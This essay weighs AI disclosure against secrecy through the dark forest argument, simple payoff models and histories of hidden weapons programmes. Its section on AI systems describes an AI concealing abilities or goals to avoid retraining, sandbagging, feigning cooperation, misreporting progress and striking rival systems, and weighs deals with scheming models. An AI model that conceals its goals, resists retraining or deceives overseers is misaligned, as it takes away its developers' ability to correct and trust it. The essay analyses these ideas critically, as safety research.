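Even if foreign spies already know about a system, public disclosure could help domestic competitors. A reader of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay pointed out that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published scores, wide access and talkative employees could show competitors which research to pursue and help them persuade investors to fund it. Competitors could also train their own models on the disclosed model's answers, a technique called distillation. The same information would help open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, so some of the gains could spread to people whom nobody can monitor.

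Kokotajlo argues that competitors are already racing nearly as hard as they can, and that project leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the downsides of openness. He adds that a safety case contains little that would help a rival go faster. This argument is convincing for safety cases but less so for his other proposals. Rivals can see from a leaderboard that a result is possible, and some of the 10,000 outside researchers might pass on what they learn.

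Another participant in the discussion suggested judging disclosure by its effect on safety. A lead over domestic rivals is valuable if the company uses the extra time to make its system safer. If it would not, losing some of the lead does little harm, and outside scrutiny could be worth more. The participant also suspected that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while the public lacks a credible source and can dismiss the same rumours as hype. If so, secrecy hides more from critics than from competitors. One worry in the thread, however, was that companies that spend more on protecting their secrets may also spend more on safety, in which case disclosure rules could put the less reckless companies at a disadvantage.

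Since then, Kokotajlo has come to favour more openness. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he said that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The remark accompanied an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would advance slowly together. Rivals would learn a lot from one another, but the agreement would limit how they could use it.

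This deals with the objection only if governments make the agreement. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. A company that published its methods without such an agreement would still help its competitors.

### Whether notification leaves too few people in charge

The few officials who are notified confidentially may depend on the company for nearly all their facts, and they cannot ask most independent experts for advice. If Kokotajlo is right about the President, they may also come to share the company's interest in keeping the project secret.

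*Total research transparency would be nice* describes confidential review from the perspective of someone who ran METR's 2026 assessment of several AI companies. Every question on the questionnaire sent to the companies had to have an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment. The evaluators could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could decide what to remove from the published report. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

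For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. During one exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding the work's progress from his manager. When the evaluators could finally talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small group will miss things. However, METR was relying on the companies' cooperation, and an agency with the legal power to demand documents could ask broader questions.

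Defenders of confidential notification can reply that a small group need not consist of insiders. Apollo's proposed board could include independent experts, who have less to gain from approving a model, and whistleblowers would have somewhere to go if the board failed. Officials can also veto a decision, which even a well-informed public cannot do. Apollo admits that an outside board may not be enough if others can overrule or disband it, citing the trouble over OpenAI's earlier board.

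Publicity also might not spread power more widely. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project essay argued that power belongs to whoever chooses the system's goals, that if a company announced a democratic process for choosing them, the government might take it over, and that no existing voting method could reliably combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity is enough, but Kokotajlo expects only that a group will find it harder to seize power when the rest of society knows what AI systems it has.

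Some proposals fall between telling everyone and telling only officials. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The METR evaluator would prefer nearly complete openness but does not expect to get it, because that openness would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. The evaluator expects outside auditors will have to do much of the checking instead, and is especially enthusiastic about auditors working inside the companies.

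A government could also combine Ball and Kokotajlo's anonymous announcements with confidential notification. An agency would receive the full details of a new model, and the public would learn that some company had reached a dangerous capability. People would then know there was something to ask about, but they could not judge the safety case themselves. They would have to rely on the agency and the auditors, who would need permission to disagree with the company publicly.

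## The dark forest argument for hiding

According to the dark forest argument, even peaceful actors should hide if they cannot trust or deter one another, because a rival that sees them might destroy them. Developers who want to protect a lead have a lesser fear, that rivals will copy them. Writers developed the argument to explain why humans have found no aliens, but it also applies to governments with advanced AI, to AI companies and to AI systems themselves.

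### Civilisations in space

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of aliens, given the age and size of the universe. The astronomer and author David Brin surveyed possible answers in his 1983 paper *The 'Great Silence'*. According to a lecture summary of the paper, one answer was that some civilisation had sent out "deadly probes", machines that copy themselves and destroy any species they find. Perhaps only one civilisation in 10,000 would have to be hostile, and the others might avoid leaking radio signals. In *Xenology*, Brin added that a civilisation might release such machines by accident.

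The argument gets its name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. Liu compared the universe to a forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter trying not to make a sound. A hunter who comes across anyone else, even an infant or an angel, opens fire, because waiting to learn who it is could be fatal. The reasoning rests on five premises:

- Survival matters more than anything an actor could gain from contact.
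- Nobody can reliably know another's intentions.
- A weak actor can become a strong one before others have time to react.
- A first strike usually destroys its target.
- The attacker stays hidden, so nobody punishes it.

Liu also assumed that civilisations compete for a fixed amount of matter. This assumption makes conflict more plausible, but *Dark Forest Theory*, a mathematical model revised in September 2026, reaches its results without it.

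The argument is for both hiding and striking first, and some simple versions make the case for each look stronger than it is. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) describes a game in which Earth can stay silent or broadcast, and aliens who hear a broadcast can reply, ignore it or attack. Earth loses 1 if they attack and gets 0 otherwise. Silence must be the best choice in this game because contact never benefits Earth.

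### When it pays to be seen

Suppose that being seen brings an actor a gain of 5 if the other side is peaceful and a loss of 100 if it strikes, and that hiding brings 0. If the chance of a strike is *p*, the expected value of revealing oneself is

5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. An actor that is 95% sure the other side is peaceful should still hide, though only just. If the loss were 1,000, the limit would fall to about 0.5%.

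The example assumes that hiding always works. Suppose instead that the other side finds a hidden actor with probability *h*, and that an actor found this way runs the same risk of a strike but gains nothing from contact. Hiding then has an expected value of −100*hp*, and it pays to reveal oneself if

5(1 − *p*) > 100*p*(1 − *h*).

The limit on *p* rises to about 9% if discovery is 50% likely and to 33% if it is 90% likely, so an actor that others will probably find anyway has much less reason to hide.

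More generally, hiding is better in the mathematical model if the extra risk of destruction from being visible, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the drawbacks of hiding. If the loss is large enough, this holds whenever some actors are hostile and hiding makes detection less likely. The author also simulated a hundred civilisations, a tenth of them hostile, in which successful strategies spread. The share that broadcast their presence fell from 70% to 5% or less in all twelve runs. When no civilisations were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

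The case for striking first needs stronger assumptions. Suppose two civilisations have found each other, and a strike takes few resources and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. A civilisation that waits is destroyed with probability *rq*, where *r* is the chance that the other side strikes. One that attacks is destroyed with probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Attacking is therefore safer only if *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, a civilisation should attack only if it thinks the other side is more than 30% likely to strike.

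Liu's characters reason that even two peaceful civilisations will end up fighting, because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. *Dark Forest Theory* finds that this "chain of suspicion" often stops. If 10% of civilisations would attack no matter what and strikes succeed 70% of the time, the peaceful ones can all wait, because 10% is below the 30% chance that a strike fails. They could still end up fighting if each is unsure what the others will do. A civilisation that thinks peaceful strangers are equally likely to wait or attack is safer attacking if strikes succeed more than 45% of the time.

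### Retaliation, repeated dealings and third parties

The threat of retaliation lowers the chance of a strike. If a rival would gain 20 by destroying its target and lose 100 if someone retaliated, it should expect a net loss from attacking once the chance of retaliation exceeds 20%. Suppose this threat reduces the chance of a strike from 10% to 3%. In the first example, revealing oneself would then bring an expected gain of 1.85 instead of an expected loss of 5.5. But a threat deters only rivals who know about it, so an actor that hides its strength gives up some of this protection.

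Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* uses the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that at least some scenarios of alien attack are exaggerated. An attacker could not be sure of killing every survivor, and the target might have become stronger than the attacker by the time the weapons arrived.

Kuusela and Roy's *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024) simulated a harsher world, in which attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. If attacking carried no penalty, a strong civilisation always attacked a weaker one that might overtake it. If both sides had a moral reluctance to attack, equal to a tenth of the loss from being destroyed, and each knew this about the other, the strong one never attacked. When each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other had no such reluctance, the strong civilisation attacked up to 23% of the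 time and the weak one hid 30–50% of the time. The margin of error on the attack figure was nearly 25 percentage points, so the simulation is better evidence that doubt makes weak actors hide than that it makes strong ones attack.

Repeated dealings do not always raise the limit. If an actor can gain 5 in every round but faces the same independent risk of a strike each time, the limit stays at 4.8%, because each round adds risk along with reward. But if a peaceful first meeting shows that the other side is safe, ten rounds of trade would bring 50 for a single risk, and revealing oneself would be worthwhile up to a 33% chance of a strike.

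The prospect of future trade can also give the other side a reason to hold back. Suppose it gains 5 from each round of peace, or 20 once from attacking and nothing afterwards. It will keep the peace if it values each round at least 75% as much as the one before. This deterrent works only if the victim survives and stops trading, or someone else punishes the attacker.

Other parties may see an attack and join in, as Nautilus notes in its account of Korhonen's argument. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike assumed everyone knew who else was there. Dam drops that assumption. In one example, an actor whose strikes succeed 90% of the time faces a known aggressor whose attacks succeed 99% of the time. Over three periods, the actor survives an expected 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

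That advantage is secure only if the actor puts the chance that an unseen party will intervene at 44.5% or less. Above this limit, striking is worse under some beliefs about what the unseen party would do. If the actor looks two hundred periods past the first, the limit falls to 3.9%. Dam doesn't conclude that restraint is always better, since an unseen party might attack an actor that waits or help one that strikes.

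The more unseen parties there are, the more possible attackers there are, which strengthens the case for hiding. But Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist, and that something may be keeping them from attacking one another. An actor that has survived while visible to many capable neighbours has some evidence that being seen is not usually fatal.

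### States and developers

In this argument, a state fears a preventive attack on its AI project, such as bombing or sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that a rival might consider one because a country that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, and eventually gain a decisive military advantage. IAPS expects China to watch American development closely for this reason.

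Another essay in AI Frontiers defends threats to sabotage a project aimed at artificial superintelligence (ASI). Researchers at RAND had called such threats "unilateral and coercive", but the essay describes them as self-defence against a rival seeking total dominance. A government that expects its rivals to think this way has a motive to hide its project. However, a rival that discovers the project may take the secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance, and the government will have missed the chance to offer limits or inspections beforehand.

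A developer might similarly fear that its own government will seize its system or shut it down. VandeHei's report that the American administration had rejected or pulled back several models suggests that this fear has some basis. But the dark forest analogy is weaker here, because the company can go to court and the government can punish it for hiding something.

Suppose a company gains 5 if it discloses a system and officials let it keep running. It loses 20 if they shut down a system it disclosed and 100 if they shut down one it hid, because discovery also brings prosecutions and a loss of trust. Suppose also that officials have an even chance of finding a hidden system, and that they shut down any system they know about with probability *p*, whether or not the company disclosed it. Disclosure is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* and hiding is worth −50*p*, so disclosure is better at every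 value of *p*. Hiding could still be better if discovery were very unlikely or if the government treated honest companies as harshly as dishonest ones. Officials who want companies to come forward therefore have to limit how much companies lose by disclosing.

### AI systems

The argument applies even to an AI system that feels no fear. If the system is pursuing a goal, its developer could retrain it to pursue a different one, making the original goal less likely to be achieved. A system that can plan could therefore have a reason to hide its abilities or its goal until nobody can change that goal.

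Bostrom described such a plan in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI system that has become very good at improving itself enters a "covert preparation phase". It works out a long-term plan, conceals its abilities and may pretend to be cooperative while it gains resources. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. In controlled tests, researchers have found that some models can deliberately understate their abilities.

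Bostrom's system hides mainly from people. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), the investor Albert Wenger suggests that superintelligent systems might also hide from one another. Each might conclude that others would attack if it revealed itself, even if none of them shared human goals. To "stay dark", it would avoid gathering enough resources to attract attention. Wenger finds this somewhat reassuring and sees it as a reason to have many such systems, although he accepts that they might join forces against humanity.

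Wenger also compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, but the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each knew that the other had nuclear weapons. AI systems that hid well would not know whom to be deterred by. A system might still hold back because it suspected that others were watching, as Dam's work on unseen parties suggests, but suspicion would deter it less reliably than a known threat. People would also find it hard to tell a system that planned to stay small forever from one in Bostrom's preparation phase.

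An author writing as A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that an AI system would find its rivals, locate all their backups and destroy both in a single strike, which people would mistake for a technical failure. The system would report its own progress as unremarkable so that people would not intervene. Some systems might prefer to cooperate, but the author argues that a single one built to destroy others would force all the rest to attack first.

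The last step repeats the chain of suspicion, and it does not follow. One hostile system is a reason for the others to be careful, but they should strike first only if an attack is likely enough and their own strike is likely to work. As A. Nobody concedes, an advanced system could keep hidden copies, and destroying all of them would be difficult. If a strike succeeded only 30% of the time, then under the earlier model, attacking would be the better choice only when the chance of being attacked was above 70%. Peaceful systems could also warn people about the hostile one, an option the forum post mostly ignores.

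### How well the premises fit AI

Hiding is difficult even in space. Andrews, in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, notes that Earth has been leaking radio signals for decades, and quotes the astrophysicist Moiya McTier, who doubts that every civilisation would choose to hide. The blog post *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* adds that powerful civilisations could look at every star, and asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were hiding. AI projects are easier to find than distant planets because they occupy data centres at fixed addresses, draw large amounts of power and buy chips from a few suppliers. A rival may therefore know where a project is without knowing what it has built.

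The premise that survival outweighs every other gain fits AI projects badly. A company can survive a shutdown order, and a country can rebuild a data centre. Losing to a rival's superintelligence could be far worse, but a state would face that danger whether or not it revealed its own project. An AI system's loss from being discovered depends on its goals and on what happens to it afterwards. A developer that stores the system's weights instead of deleting them could run it again.

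Intentions are hard to verify on Earth too, but people have better ways of trying. American and Chinese officials can speak within minutes, while messages between stars take years. Promises alone are weak evidence because a hostile government can make them as easily as a peaceful one. A costly signal is better evidence, provided that a peaceful government would be willing to send it and a hostile one would not. Admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre might qualify, since a government planning a surprise would have more to lose. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an AI system in different situations and examine their internal activity, though neither method reliably shows what the system would do if it could no longer be stopped.

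The premise that capability can jump fits AI best, because automated research could widen a lead within months. In another simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*, civilisations grew at different rates and reasoned about whether to attack. Those that were not hostile struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. Removing sudden jumps in capability halved the overall rate of such attacks, from 36% to 18%. The attacks nearly stopped when the author made attackers give up a hundred times as much to strike. In this model, a large gap in strength and attacks that took little from the attacker were enough to cause violence without any hostile civilisations.

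A first strike on an AI project would probably only delay it, since the developer could have copies of the weights elsewhere and its staff would still know how to build the system. Destroying the chip factories that supply it would do more damage, but would also hurt many other countries. The attacker might also be identified, since investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack, and a missile strike is even harder to disguise. A victim with nuclear weapons or strong allies could then retaliate.

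These differences weaken the case for attacking AI projects more than the case for hiding them. A project that has little to gain from being known may still prefer to stay hidden if there is a small chance of sabotage. It is harder to tell whether one side's silence makes the other more likely to attack. That depends on how states bargain when they are unsure of each other's strength.

### When an AI system would do better to bargain

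Hiding is also risky for an AI system, because its developer may discover what it is doing or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. The system might do better to reveal itself if the developer could credibly offer it something in return.

Suppose a system values complete success at 100 and thinks hiding gives it a 2% chance of achieving it. Hiding is then worth 2. If its developer offers a deal worth 5 and the system thinks there is a 60% chance the developer will keep its word, accepting is worth 3. But if the system's chance of success rises to 10%, hiding is worth 10 and it should refuse. Deals are therefore most promising with systems capable enough to be useful but too weak to expect to win, and with systems whose goals a developer can partly satisfy with few resources.

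*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) explores this possibility for scheming systems that are not yet powerful enough to take over. Such a system might admit to scheming, or help make later systems safer, in exchange for future payment. It has a reason to accept the deal because the next model may not share its goals.

The main obstacle is a commitment problem. Once a system reveals a hidden ability or goal, its developer can retrain it and pay nothing. The system may also suspect that the offer is a test, since developers often put models in invented situations. A developer could make its promises more believable by keeping smaller ones first, stating publicly which kinds of offers are always genuine, and giving an outside trustee the money or the authority to pay.

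In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals could become trapped, with each side trying to act first because it expects the other to try to disempower it. They propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then benefit from many small exchanges, and each would have something to lose by attacking. However, a system could use its property to gain the power that people were worried about, and courts could not enforce a contract against a system that had become stronger than the state.

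Developers also have trouble verifying what a system discloses about itself. A system can prove that it has a hidden ability by using it, but it cannot easily prove that it has no others or that it has described its goals honestly. Rewarding confessions might also encourage systems to invent faults. It would be safer to reward things the developer can check, such as a working demonstration or evidence that another system is hiding something.

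A system worried about a stronger rival has a further reason to come forward. Its developer has computers, security staff and access to the authorities, and could protect it in ways it could not protect itself while hiding. The developer would also learn about the rival, which might otherwise have stayed hidden.

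## What secret weapons programmes concealed, and for how long

Governments have hidden powerful technologies before, and archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed how well the secrecy worked. These cases are a partial test of two predictions about AI: that secrecy gives a developer more time against its rivals, and that foreign spies will learn of a hidden project before the public at home does.

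### The Manhattan Project

The United States began building an atomic bomb in earnest in 1942 and kept the work secret from the public until it bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion. Its site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, housed about 75,000 workers, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, but only a handful of people in the government knew the full extent of the work.

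Officials first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they feared that Germany was moving faster, and they wanted more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had told Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two House party leaders in person, along with the science adviser Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall. Stimson and Bush later told the Senate's leaders and two senators who handled military spending. One of those two senators, Elmer Thomas, got a phone call an hour before the meeting instructing him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no questions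 about the item.

A few members of Congress noticed something odd. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites at his own expense, kept asking to visit Oak Ridge, and officials kept refusing without telling him why. The under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), wrote in a memo that he tried to reassure Engel and two colleagues. He told them that this was the government's most secret and most important project, that Bush and other eminent people supported it, and that he himself did not know what it was. If that last claim was true, he could not have judged the spending he was defending either. Engel was eventually allowed to visit, but only after the White House approved it.

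Harry Truman also asked about the project while he was a senator investigating wartime waste, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. President Roosevelt did not tell him about it even when Truman became vice president. Stimson first mentioned the bomb to Truman on 12 April 1945, the day Roosevelt died, and briefed him fully about two weeks later. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written for that briefing by the project's commander, estimated that each bomb would be as powerful as 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Truman used the weapon less than four months after first hearing of it.

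Soviet leaders had known about the project for years. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet agents reported shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon. The Soviets had assumed that nobody could develop one in the foreseeable future. The reports changed their minds, and the government took more interest in its own nuclear scientists as a result. This is good evidence that a rival can gain a lot just from learning that others think something is possible. It is also evidence that a government can fail to keep even that much secret.

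American security officers did not realise how badly they had failed to stop spying on the Manhattan Project. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that they opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. Yet *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's 1944 internal history, declassified 70 years later, which claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Officials who make this mistake may keep withholding facts from their own legislature to protect a secret that the enemy already has.

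### What the missing papers revealed

The secrecy was also a clue that a weapons programme existed. From early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission out of the journals, and American scientists later agreed. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project, as the news site Scientific Russia recounts.

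Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because no American had responded to an important discovery he made with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. His remark is third-hand, from a book by the physicist Herbert York that the bookseller Ptak quotes.

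Flerov's letter deserves only limited credit, because spies had been sending reports since the previous year and the government recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project. Still, he reached the right conclusion from a few journals because he knew what they would normally have contained. Scientists could have made the missing papers harder to notice by continuing to publish some ordinary work on the subject, or by restricting publication before the subject became popular. AI companies already withhold many results for commercial reasons, so outsiders can conclude less than Flerov could when one stops publishing on a topic.

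### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and then built the largest such programme in history. From the mid-1970s, much of the research took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian work (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

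In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military anthrax plant in the city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and spores escaped through a vent. At least 68 people died, and officials blamed tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. The first report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. As more details emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. Analysts recognised the possible significance of this evidence only after the rumours began.

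Even then, outsiders could not settle the matter. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical. CIA analysts thought some victims had eaten contaminated meat after the leak, but Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The United States had meanwhile accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. This false alarm probably made Meselson and others more doubtful of the accurate accusation about Sverdlovsk. As late as 1989, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

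That October, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme's enormous scope, including its work on genetically engineered pathogens. A rival that discovers a secret may have its own reasons to keep it. Britain quietly told the United States, but neither government told the public. President Bush did not raise the reports with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their meeting in December, when Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position were more pressing.

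Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose them, but they kept the cover story. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the government's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry gave way. After the British and American ambassadors protested in May, the official in charge of the arms industry sent Gorbachev a letter giving a very selective account of the programme. It is not clear how much Gorbachev had known before, but Hoffman concludes from the letter that officials lied to their own president as well as to the world. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991, after long negotiations, and left more suspicious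 than before.

Russia admitted the cause of the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told Bush that they had resulted from an accident at a biological weapons plant, and he said so publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. Meselson's team could now visit the city, interview families and see autopsy slides. Their paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

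The cover story about the meat lasted 13 years, and in 1998 a general in the Russian defence ministry still denied that the military site had caused the deaths. Experts still disagreed about the size of the leak. Meselson's team estimated it at no more than a gram, which could have come from defensive research that the treaty allowed. American analysts thought it must have been pounds. The analysts had been right about the cause but had underestimated the programme. After Sverdlovsk, the Soviets built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The Americans did not learn its full extent until a team visited in 1995.

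### Iraq before 1991

Unlike the Soviet biologists, Iraq's nuclear scientists worked in a country that admitted international inspectors. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not using nuclear material for weapons. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. One of them, Thorne (1992), recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they saw little more than a quarter of the site. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to those they inspected.

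Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, blame the rules more than the inspectors. The system was good at checking that a country's declaration was correct but poor at checking that it was complete. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. A government did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build most of a secret plant without breaking any rule. It also had little duty to report research or manufacturing that did not involve nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but officials had come to see this as confrontational and thought they needed a compelling case first.

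Iraq was within a few years of producing a nuclear weapon when it lost the Gulf War in early 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear programme and accept much more intrusive inspections. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. Inspectors who arrived in May found that bombing had wrecked the buildings and that someone had removed the equipment and burned records. At Tarmiya, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for the factory Iraq said had stood there.

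Photographs of Tarmiya, in Iraq, went to Manhattan Project veterans who had worked with calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had abandoned this method decades earlier, and some commentators called it obsolete, but it suited Iraq, which did not care much about efficiency. Reconnaissance images also showed Iraqis digging up large discs, the calutrons' magnets, as soon as the first inspection team left. The next team tracked the magnets to a military camp and arrived without warning. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

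On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September, inspectors found documents on the design of a bomb in two buildings in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for days, trying to get the papers back. The inspectors could do this only because Iraq had lost a war, and few governments would otherwise accept such searches.

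The IAEA spent the next six years improving its ordinary rules, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing ones. Under it, governments report on much more of their nuclear industry, including some research, manufacturing and exports that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site and seek access to other places to resolve questions about the information a country has supplied. They can also take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

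The negotiators left gaps in the protocol to get agreement. Countries do not have to report trade in equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, for example, and the protocol binds only countries that accept it. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted it, but Iran, Brazil, Egypt and three others with more than one nuclear facility had not.

### Iraq in 2003

Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 and closed its weapons programmes soon afterwards. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, notes that Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, believing that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking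 nuclear ones.

Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present, it could not easily prove that they were gone. In 1995, after the minister who had run the weapons programmes defected, the government admitted that it had hidden missiles from inspectors but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The United Nations could not verify this and began more intrusive inspections. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that both further revelations and continued denial made other countries less likely to lift their economic sanctions.

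Historians have offered different explanations for Saddam's behaviour. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that he valued such weapons mainly because of Iran. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the investigators found that he had been deliberately ambiguous about whether he had them, to deter Iran. The ambiguity was so effective that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons.

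A competing explanation is that Saddam obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the security services that kept him alive. He had some reason to worry, since the United States had gathered intelligence through the inspections. If this explanation is right, the Americans and the inspectors mistook his fear of being overthrown for evidence of weapons, and he wasn't trying to bluff them. An AI company could cause a similar misunderstanding by refusing inspectors access in order to protect its trade secrets, especially if it had misled them before.

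It is also hard to say how much the ambiguity contributed to the war. Debs and Monteiro argue on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, contrasts scholars of the security school, who emphasise weapons and terrorism, with those of the hegemony school, who hold that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. Ambiguity probably mattered on either view, since it gave the American government its public case for war. But if the hegemony school is right, better proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the invasion.

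### South Africa's bombs

South Africa also gave up secret weapons before telling anyone, but with a much better outcome. Its white-minority government had completed six nuclear devices and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk stopped production in 1989. The programme began as research into explosives for mining, and officials disagree about when it became military. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists dates for the change from 1974 onwards. According to a 1994 history by the Institute for Science and International Security, officials said they had planned to keep the bombs secret until a crisis and then reveal them to get Western governments to help South Africa. Members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition to white rule, doubted that the government had meant only to make threats.

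Foreign governments found out about South Africa's nuclear weapons programme early. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence detected preparations at a test site in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. Under Western pressure, South Africa abandoned the site but continued its programme. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, later said that in 1976 the Soviets had suggested possible responses to the Americans, including a pre-emptive strike on the enrichment plant, and that the Americans had rejected a strike. His word is the only evidence for this. If he was right, a partly hidden programme came under the kind of threat that the dark forest argument predicts, but nobody carried out the threat.

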